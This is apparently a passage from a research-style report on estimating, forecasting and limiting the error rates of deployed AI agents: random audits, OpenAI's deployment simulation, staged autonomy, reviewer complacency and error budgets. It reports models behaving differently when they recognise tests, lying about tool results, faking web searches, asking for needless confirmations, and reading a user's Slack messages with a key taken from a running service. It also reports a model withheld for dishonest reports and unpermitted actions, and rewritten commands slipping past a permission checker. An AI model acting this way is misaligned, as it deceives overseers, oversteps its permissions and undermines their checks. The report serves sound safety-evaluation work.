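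In the four-agent simulation, random audits kept the largest bias below 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals contained the truth 93.9% to 95.0% of the time. Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs a test on real agents with working judges. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) reports that Pinterest already uses a related method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. It takes daily random samples that favour widely seen and risky content. A language model labels the samples, so labelling mistakes can still bias the result. The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* that used judges sent low-confidence cases to experts, along with a random sample of high-confidence ones. They could estimate an error rate from those reviews if they recorded the sampling probabilities.

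Random audits do not correct for human mistakes. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues and disagreed on eight. In seven of those eight, one labeller had missed a defect. If reviewers miss a fifth of errors and raise no false alarms, the estimate will be a fifth too low, however many cases they review.

Ruling out rare errors also requires checking many cases. Even if the 935 unflagged refunds in the sample had contained no errors, the error rate among all unflagged refunds could still have been as high as 0.32%. Meta has people label samples of posts to measure violations on its platforms, and it likewise reports only an upper limit for the rarest kinds.

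### Checking the results as they arrive

Staff will probably check the estimate every day and stop reviewing once it seems precise enough. Each extra check gives an ordinary 95% confidence interval another chance to miss the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however often staff check and whenever they stop.

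One way to build the interval is to bet against every possible error rate. For each candidate rate, the deployer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on whether the next audit result will be above or below that rate. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20. The deployer rules out any candidate whose dollar grows to $20, and the remaining candidates form the interval.

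Ameur and colleagues compared ordinary intervals with a confidence sequence in 200 simulated streams of 3,000 trajectories, checking both after every trajectory. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence.

The extra protection requires more human labels. On Chatbot Arena, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed about 870 labels to get an interval ten points wide in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, and the best competing method needed about 1,100. Analyzing a simple random sample only once would require at most 385 labels for the same width. Like the earlier error bounds, the guarantee holds only if the tasks are independent and the agent doesn't change.

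## Predicting error rates before release

A random audit needs trajectories from real use, which an unreleased agent does not have. Before release, developers rely mostly on tests made from difficult or invented prompts. These tests can expose weaknesses, but they do not show how often a model will misbehave with real users. OpenAI has developed a way to forecast that rate by having the new model respond to real conversations that users had with its predecessor.

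### Why difficult tests do not give a rate

OpenAI's safety reports use Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the harassment prompts, but that only about 0.07% of its responses to ChatGPT users contained harassment. The first rate is about 400 times higher because OpenAI chose difficult prompts.

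Developers cannot predict the failure rate in real use by scaling the rate on test prompts by a fixed factor, because the factor changes from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on test prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such failures in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. One possible reason is that the prompts are based on older models' mistakes, and a new model may make different ones.

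Coverage is also narrow, because someone has to think of a misbehaviour before writing a test for it. Few test writers would have thought of what OpenAI now calls calculator hacking, a misbehaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each trajectory from six groups of standard tests came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of each group as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

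A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the measured error rate in either direction. The model may behave better because it expects a grade, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, includes outside evaluations with both problems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it measured as substantial evidence about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises, but could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake had influenced its behaviour.

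### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps. Suppose a developer wants to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and has conversations from the model now in use:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response.
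3. An automated search looks through these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for an automated judge. The share of responses the judge flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge, with the same instructions, measures the new model's production traffic, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

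Fixing the judge's instructions in advance prevents the developer from adjusting a definition to fit the outcome. But since the same judge produces the forecast and the later measurement, the two can agree even when the judge is wrong.

The method simulates only one response per conversation, so it can miss problems that develop as a user and the new model react to each other. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. Sample size also limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a lower limit of about one in 200,000 messages.

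### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as help with violent crime, or harmful treatment of vulnerable users. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

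The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts, which were made without knowledge of the outcomes but not entirely before release.

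The simulation was compared with two simpler forecasts. The no-change forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other forecast converts a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts into a rate in real use, using a line fitted to the three earlier models.

### What the forecasts got right

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while the Challenging Prompts did so in seven. When the other kinds of misbehaviour were included, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

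The simulation's 12-to-7 lead over the Challenging Prompts exaggerates the difference between them. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored zero failures, so the test predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation is right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

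The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all three releases, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

The search for new behaviours succeeded once, when researchers ran it retrospectively on the simulation of GPT-5.1. It found calculator hacking, the only new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind would occur more than about three times per 100,000 responses, and a search of real conversations after release found none. This result depends on the search finding anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that it does.

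### What the forecasts got wrong

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. These six behaviours include its best and worst results:

| Per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual (no-change forecast) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
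| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. A developer relying on it would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

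They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If p is the forecast and θ the actual rate, the penalty is

penalty = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals θ. Large misses on common behaviours dominate the average. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast. Without lying about tools, it would have lost by more than twice as much. An overall result that depends so heavily on single behaviours does not settle which forecast is better.

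The simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much. The comparison for those 11 behaviours also favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least that factor for each of them.

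The advantage over the Challenging Prompts is also less certain for rates than for directions. The simulation predicted rates more accurately for six of nine kinds of harmful content, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But the researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered before release.

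GPT-5.4 remains the only release with a full set of blind forecasts and published outcomes. OpenAI published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but later reported that it had changed its simulation too much to check them fairly.

### Unrealistic simulation and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use, or because users bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. If A is its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its simulated rate on its own conversations, and C its actual rate, then

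A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A/B measures the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the simulation stay the same. B/C measures the effect of the simulation, because the model and the traffic stay the same. The two effects can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, which they have since fixed. When OpenAI repeated the check on GPT-5.5 for its report on GPT-5.6, the simulated rates still differed from the actual ones by a median factor of 1.5, and chance could not explain all the differences.

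One way to reduce this problem is to simulate the old model too and compare the two simulations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. If the simulation understates a behaviour by the same proportion for both models, the ratio between them is still right. For harassment, the simulated rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 37.6 and 36.5, while the actual rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual rate than 36.5. Across all nine kinds of harmful content for GPT-5.4, however, this adjustment improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged.

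Changes in traffic mattered less in these releases, but they could matter more when a new model comes with new tools and people start asking for different things. Rates also vary while a single model is in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week than between models, partly because OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the model. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

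### Whether models recognise the simulation

Real conversations contain few of the signs that give a test away. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real traffic, a simulation of it, and standard tests, on three measures of test awareness:

| | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
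| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming, such as deception or sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The last two columns rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, so they miss any suspicion it does not write down. Even real traffic sometimes looks like a test, often because users are trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

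This is good evidence that simulated chats seem ordinary to the model. It does not follow that simulated work with tools does too.

### Why agents are harder to simulate

The main study excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. A retailer's refund agent would typically use the API, so the ChatGPT results are only indirect evidence about such an agent.

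Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. Suppose the old version of a refund agent looked up an order and issued the refund, but the new version first requests the customer's address history. The old trajectory doesn't contain a response to that request. Connecting the new version to the live system would provide one, but could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

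Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They worked with about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff and gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that it could repeat earlier results, including temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
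- read-only access to network services

The researchers measured realism by showing a judge the real ending of a trajectory and a simulated one, and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A perfect simulation would produce a rate of 50%, but so would a judge that could not tell good simulations from bad ones. The researchers tried to reduce this second possibility by improving the judge and the tool simulator in turn.

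A simulation can produce realistic trajectories and still forecast error rates poorly. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, but this did not test whether the simulation could predict a new model's behaviour. In a better test, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. However, some of the simulated conversations came from staff use of an early version of GPT-5.6, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's traffic.

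OpenAI later ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times (0.135%) and Astra 34 times (0.063%), a fall of 53%. With so few flags, the true fall could be from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

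Test awareness makes this comparison harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If Astra was more careful because it suspected a test, the simulation overstates the improvement. When every task on which either model's reasoning showed such signs was excluded, the fall was about 57%, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, so Astra may more often suspect a test without its reasoning showing it.

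### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to its release in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

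*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models, and 95% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of 11. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although they are older than the behaviour. Hiding the model's chain of thought from the judge, which outsiders usually cannot see either, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

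The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That figure is a poor guide to how much worse the forecasts were, because it cannot use the same measure as the average of 3.6, which covers eight behaviours including these six. The forecasts were probably worse because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved the long sequences of tool calls that agents make.

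Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat conversations, and a judge model checked the answers for any misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also scored 11 of the models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct, so the agreement may mean that both methods mostly measure ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share this bias.

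A retailer is better placed than an outside researcher to predict error rates before release because it has its customers' past requests. If its privacy terms allow, it could replay those requests with its current model and a candidate model, using a simulated payment tool, and compare how often each breaks its constraints. It could detect that an agent had paid the wrong account without seeing the models' reasoning.

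## Deciding what the agent may do without approval

A deployer can let an agent take some actions alone and require a person's approval for others. To decide which, the deployer divides the agent's actions into classes, sets the highest error rate it will tolerate for each class, and compares that rate with the error bound from its tests.

### Setting a limit for each class of action

The tolerated rate depends on how much loss the deployer can bear:

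tolerated error rate = acceptable loss per day / (actions per day × largest loss per error)

Suppose a retailer issues 1,000 refunds of under $50 a day and can afford to lose $250 a day to mistakes. Its tolerated error rate is 250/(1,000 × 50), or 0.5%.

When the harm is not financial, the retailer can count incidents instead. Its agent opens 2,000 customer records a day, and the worry is that it will open one without checking the caller's identity. At an error rate of 0.1%, that would happen twice a day. If one in 100 of those callers is an impostor, about seven customers a year will have their data exposed. Suppose the retailer accepts this, and also accepts one wrongly closed account in 10,000. It then tests the agent on copies of its systems, with nobody correcting the agent's actions:

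| Class of action | Tolerated error rate | Test result | 95% bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records | 0.1% | 1 error in 3,000 | 0.16% | Restrict |
| Refunds under $50 | 0.5% | 1 error in 1,000 | 0.47% | Grant |
| Account closure | 0.01% | 0 errors in 300 | 1.0% | Withhold |

The agent made the fewest errors on account closures, but this is the class of action it may not take without approval. The upper bound on its error rate is 100 times the limit of 0.01%. Lowering the bound to the limit would take about 30,000 closures without an error, or eight years at ten closures a day. The retailer would do better to change the action, for example by letting the agent schedule a closure that the customer can cancel within 30 days. Mistakes would then do less harm, so the retailer could tolerate more of them.

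The agent's observed error rate on records is 0.03%, but the test was too small to rule out a rate above the limit. The retailer could run a new test of about 4,750 records and allow at most one error. Until then, it can have the software block access to a record unless the customer has entered a code sent to their phone, so the agent no longer decides whether the identity check is complete.

Taneja and Weber propose similar limits for agents that run commands on a programmer's computer. Their software sorts each command into one of 33 classes. They suggest tolerating a 10% error rate for reading files and writing documentation, 5% for ordinary commands, and 2% for changes to a program's business logic. An unattended agent may never run commands in 13 of the classes, including deleting data and reading stored passwords, however good its record, because those actions can't be undone.

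These numbers would not suit the retailer, because at a 10% error rate for reading, its agent would open 200 records a day without checking identity. The permanent ban is also stricter than the rules most organisations set for people, who sometimes delete the wrong file too. If staff wrongly close one account in 2,000, an agent with a proven rate of one in 10,000 would be an improvement.

A limit on a type of action works only if software can recognise actions of that type. An agent barred from refunds of $50 or more could pay $200 as five refunds of $40, so the retailer's limit has to cover the total for each order and customer. Taneja and Weber's software has the same weakness because it examines one command at a time. They rewrote forbidden commands in eight ways that kept the same effect, and the software recognised an average of 52% of the rewrites. It missed all three that downloaded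 a program with one command and ran it with another.

### Granting authority in stages

Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with little authority and gains more as it builds a record. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to real customers. Developers also use stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes using sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and further protections during public use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so they had time to fix security weaknesses.

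Taneja and Weber's software bases each promotion on a count of approvals. It keeps a separate count for each class of action on each resource, such as one program's code. When a person approves an action, the count rises by one, and when a person rejects one, it returns to zero. The agent may act alone once the count reaches N. If the agent's error rate is e and reviewers reject every error, the expected number of approvals before this happens is

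[1 − (1 − e)^N] / [e × (1 − e)^N]

| Tolerated error rate | Approvals needed in a row | Expected total for an agent exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The right-hand column overstates how many approvals a good agent would need. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would need about 820, on average, to reach 598 in a row without an error.

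A more serious problem with the reset is that every agent eventually passes. An agent with a 1% error rate, twice the 0.5% limit, would reach 598 in a row after about 41,000 approvals on average, which takes six weeks at 1,000 refunds a day. Each restart gives the agent another chance to pass, so a deployer could limit the number of restarts. Taneja and Weber consider a running estimate that keeps every past rejection, but they prefer the simple count because anyone can check it from the record. They acknowledge that their own product still promotes an agent after ten approvals, whatever the class.

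### Error rates with and without review

The main pitfall of staged autonomy is that a person reviews each action during the trial, but nobody does after promotion. Taneja and Weber point out that their record measures the error rate under review, while the deployer needs the rate without review. They say they know of no way to work out that rate from the record alone.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 refunds and gets 3% of them wrong. The results of the trial depend on how carefully staff check:

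| | Staff stop 90% of errors | Staff stop 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds the agent proposes | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong refunds staff reject | 270 | 30 |
| Wrong refunds customers receive | 30 | 270 |
| Wrong refunds customers would receive without review | 300 | 300 |

If staff are careful and the retailer counts only the mistakes that reach customers, it finds an error rate of 0.3%. That is within its 0.5% limit, so it stops reviewing, and the rate rises tenfold to 3%. Counting rejections would have given 2.7%, close to the true rate. But if staff are careless, rejections fall to 0.3% and the agent again looks ready to act without approval.

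A long run of approvals is weaker evidence that an agent is safe if reviewers miss errors, just as a clean result from an automated judge is weaker if the judge misses them. Reviewers who approve everything unread will give any agent a perfect record. Even if staff stop one wrong refund in ten, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds after 598 approvals in a row is about 5%, not 0.5%.

To estimate the error rate the agent would have without review, the retailer has to add the errors staff rejected to those they let through. It can estimate the number they let through by having other employees recheck a random sample of approved refunds without seeing the first decision.

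A small unattended trial measures the error rate more directly. The retailer could pick 1,000 small refunds at random, let the agent issue them alone, and have staff check each one afterwards. Even at a 3% error rate, about 30 would be wrong, costing up to $1,500. Random selection matters because staff might otherwise leave out the difficult refunds. This kind of trial does not suit irreversible actions.

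### Evaluating the person and the agent together

For actions that still need approval, the deployer has to know how well the agent and its reviewer work together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that evaluations should test the two as a pair. It responds to LabSafety Bench, which tested whether models can identify hazards in scientific laboratories and concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour objects that laboratories already rely on people, who also miss hazards, and that an imperfect agent can catch some of what they miss.

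A hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it:

share both miss = share the person misses × share of those that the agent also misses

If the person misses 20% of hazards, the agent misses 30%, and their misses are independent, then 6% of hazards (20% × 30%) get past both. An agent that fails the benchmark would still catch 70% of the hazards the person misses. The gain in percentage points is larger for a tired person. Someone on a night shift who misses half of all hazards would miss 15% with the same agent's help.

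The calculation assumes that the agent's misses are independent of the person's. If the agent misses half of the hazards that the person misses, both miss 10% of all hazards, which is two-thirds more than if their misses were independent. A correlation of only 0.22 between their misses is enough to cause this increase. If the agent misses every hazard that the person misses, it catches nothing extra, and 20% of hazards are still missed.

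Radpour expects the person and the agent to miss hazards nearly independently because a language model does not get tired, lose focus in an emergency or grow used to cutting corners. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so when the hazard itself is hard to detect. A mislabeled bottle, for example, will probably fool both of them. Radpour's joint failure rates are arithmetic examples, not measurements. The paper cites a medical study in which support from an AI system reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that a person with AI support can do better than a person alone, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent.

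### Reviewers who stop checking carefully

The calculation also holds only if people remain as careful as they were without the agent. Suppose the person relies on the agent and begins to miss 40% of hazards instead of 20%. If the misses are still independent, 12% of hazards get past both. If the agent misses half of what the person misses, 20% get past both, and the laboratory is no safer than it was without the agent.

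Radpour recognises this danger and describes uncritical trust in a wrong answer as the worst case. The paper cites research on automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because they trust it, and on the vigilance decrement, the loss of attention during long periods of watching. It also cites a 2013 study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which expert observers missed conspicuous anomalies during a routine diagnostic task.

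These findings matter more for someone who approves an agent's actions than for the laboratory worker in Radpour's example, where the agent does the checking. A person who reviews refunds sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion, and if the agent is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 checks find no error. People may then stop reviewing. According to Taneja and Weber, the maker of an agent called OpenClaw acknowledges in its published roadmap that users turn on unattended mode when approval requests come faster than they can read them. This is a developer's observation of its users, and it does not show how many people do this or how many errors they let through.

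A retailer can measure how carefully its staff review refunds by adding some it knows are wrong to the approval queue and counting how many they approve. It should repeat the check after a few months, since attention on the first day is a poor predictor of attention later. The payment system must block the planted refunds in case staff approve them.

People may be more likely to read the approval requests that matter if they get fewer requests overall. Taneja and Weber had Claude Sonnet 5 install 53 add-ons for agents while their software held or blocked its commands for review. The software interrupted the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per add-on. Letting ordinary commands through would have left only the 25 interruptions that involved permanently restricted actions. But then only the agent's own reliability would protect the user from a mistake in an ordinary command.

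### Why requirements should rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it acted on its own. In their view, coding assistants are widely used partly because programmers can review the code before it takes effect.

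The size of the difference depends on the reviewer. If a reviewer stops a share c of the agent's errors, the highest error rate the agent itself can have is

tolerated rate / (1 − c)

If a deployer tolerates errors taking effect 0.5% of the time, an agent working alone can be wrong no more often than that. A reviewer who stops 95% of errors raises the limit to 10%, while one who stops half raises it only to 1%. A deployer that relaxes its requirements because a person is involved therefore needs evidence of what share of errors that person stops.

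Rabanser and colleagues do not say what the minimum scores should be. They expect requirements to differ between uses, with stricter rules on destructive actions for coding agents. They also warn that developers can optimise for a reliability score without fixing the underlying faults, and that organisations might use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early.

### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

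Developers face a similar decision when they release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

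Both faults undermine staged autonomy. A person can't approve an action that the agent never asks about, and a trial record is of little use if it relies on the agent's false account of its work.

Beaumont (2026) calls the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while CNA (2026) says the release was scrapped in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Zeff's report that OpenAI would improve future models instead also suggests a cancellation.

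OpenAI has made public the kinds of failure behind the decision, but the standard itself is harder to pin down. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Beaumont's report gives no pass mark. OpenAI's published rules describe parts of the process:

- In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that an alignment evaluation can block a model of this kind before staff start using it.
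- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a High level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

"Sufficiently minimized" lets OpenAI decide how much risk is acceptable. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

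Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so the standard was probably at least partly that a new model be no less safe than the old one. That standard does not establish that the old model was safe enough, and it can miss moderate declines in safety. In the earlier simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a judge flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times. If a new model were flagged 51 times on the same number of tasks, 50% more, the difference could still be due to chance.

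The decision shows that safety tests can stop the release of a more capable model, even weeks before its planned launch. Zeff calls this rare for a major developer. The decision does not help a retailer judge whether the model OpenAI did release is good enough to handle refunds. The retailer would need to know the model's error rate on refunds and set its own limit for that rate.

### Error budgets and safety cases

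A deployer also needs a rule for taking authority away from the agent. It can set an error budget, which is the number of errors it will accept in a given period. At 30,000 small refunds a month and a tolerated rate of 0.5%, the retailer's budget is 150 wrong refunds. If the count reaches 150 on the 20th, staff approve every refund for the rest of the month while someone looks for the cause.

An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would use up this budget in about half of all months. At 0.4%, it would do so in fewer than 1% of months, so the retailer should look for an agent with an error rate comfortably below the limit. The retailer also has to count an estimate of unreported errors against the budget, because otherwise poor detection would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

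A safety case is a written argument for granting an agent authority, with evidence for each step. The retailer might claim that wrong small refunds will cost no more than $250 a day on average. It could support this claim with the 0.47% error bound from tests without review, a check that the payment tool blocks larger and split refunds, and a comparison showing that the test cases resemble real requests. A critic could then challenge a particular step, for instance by pointing out that the test contained too few foreign-currency refunds.

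OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train their most advanced models with reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. These proposals concern model training, so they would not replace a retailer's own case for letting an agent issue refunds.

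It is unclear how many deployers outside the AI laboratories set limits for each class of action, keep error budgets or write safety cases, or how many publish them. Taneja and Weber chose their tolerated rates themselves and did not survey the organisations that would use those rates.

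## Monitoring the agent in use

Once an agent serves real customers, its deployer can observe what no test contains, such as unanticipated requests, staff interventions and customer complaints. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that had not appeared in its tests, and that the company paused access. A retailer's error budget also works only if someone notices the errors.

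### What each signal misses

A retailer could collect six kinds of evidence about its refund agent:

| Signal | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One request in five involves a foreign currency | Whether the agent handled them correctly |
| Actions | The agent issues 1,000 refunds a day | Harm from a series of ordinary steps |
| Interventions | Staff stop the agent or correct it | Errors that staff don't notice |
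| Reversals | The retailer takes back a payment | Errors that nobody can undo, or bothers to |
| Complaints | A customer reports a missing refund | Errors in the customer's favour |
| Near misses | The payment tool blocks an unknown account | Errors that no safeguard recognises |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that individually ordinary steps can together be inconsistent with the task, so actions need checking in sequence. For example, changing an account's email address and issuing a refund are both routine, but together they could be the work of the impostor described earlier.

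The number of complaints depends on who bothers to complain. A customer will probably report receiving $20 too little but not $20 too much. Experts at a government workshop warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST). Other users leave without complaining. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that people can abandon an agent that passed every benchmark, and the deployer's records will show only an unexplained fall in use.

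*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends linking each complaint to the agent's trajectory, since many failures are visible there but not in the final output. The retailer can then look for other customers who had the same problem but did not complain.

Near misses show how much the retailer depends on its safeguards. If the payment tool blocks 40 payments a month to accounts not on file, no customer loses money, but the agent is still making the error. Rabanser and colleagues propose a shared database of agent failures modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of unsafe situations even when nobody was hurt.

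Comparing two signals can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose customers complain about 40 wrong refunds in a month, an automated judge finds 60, and 24 are on both lists. The judge found 24 of the customers' 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, there were about 100 in total. The retailer knows of 76, so about 24 remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both signals tend to pick up the same errors, so random audits are still necessary.

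### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines both its customers' agents and its own coding agent, Claude Code. For the customers' agents, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API and had its model Claude classify them:

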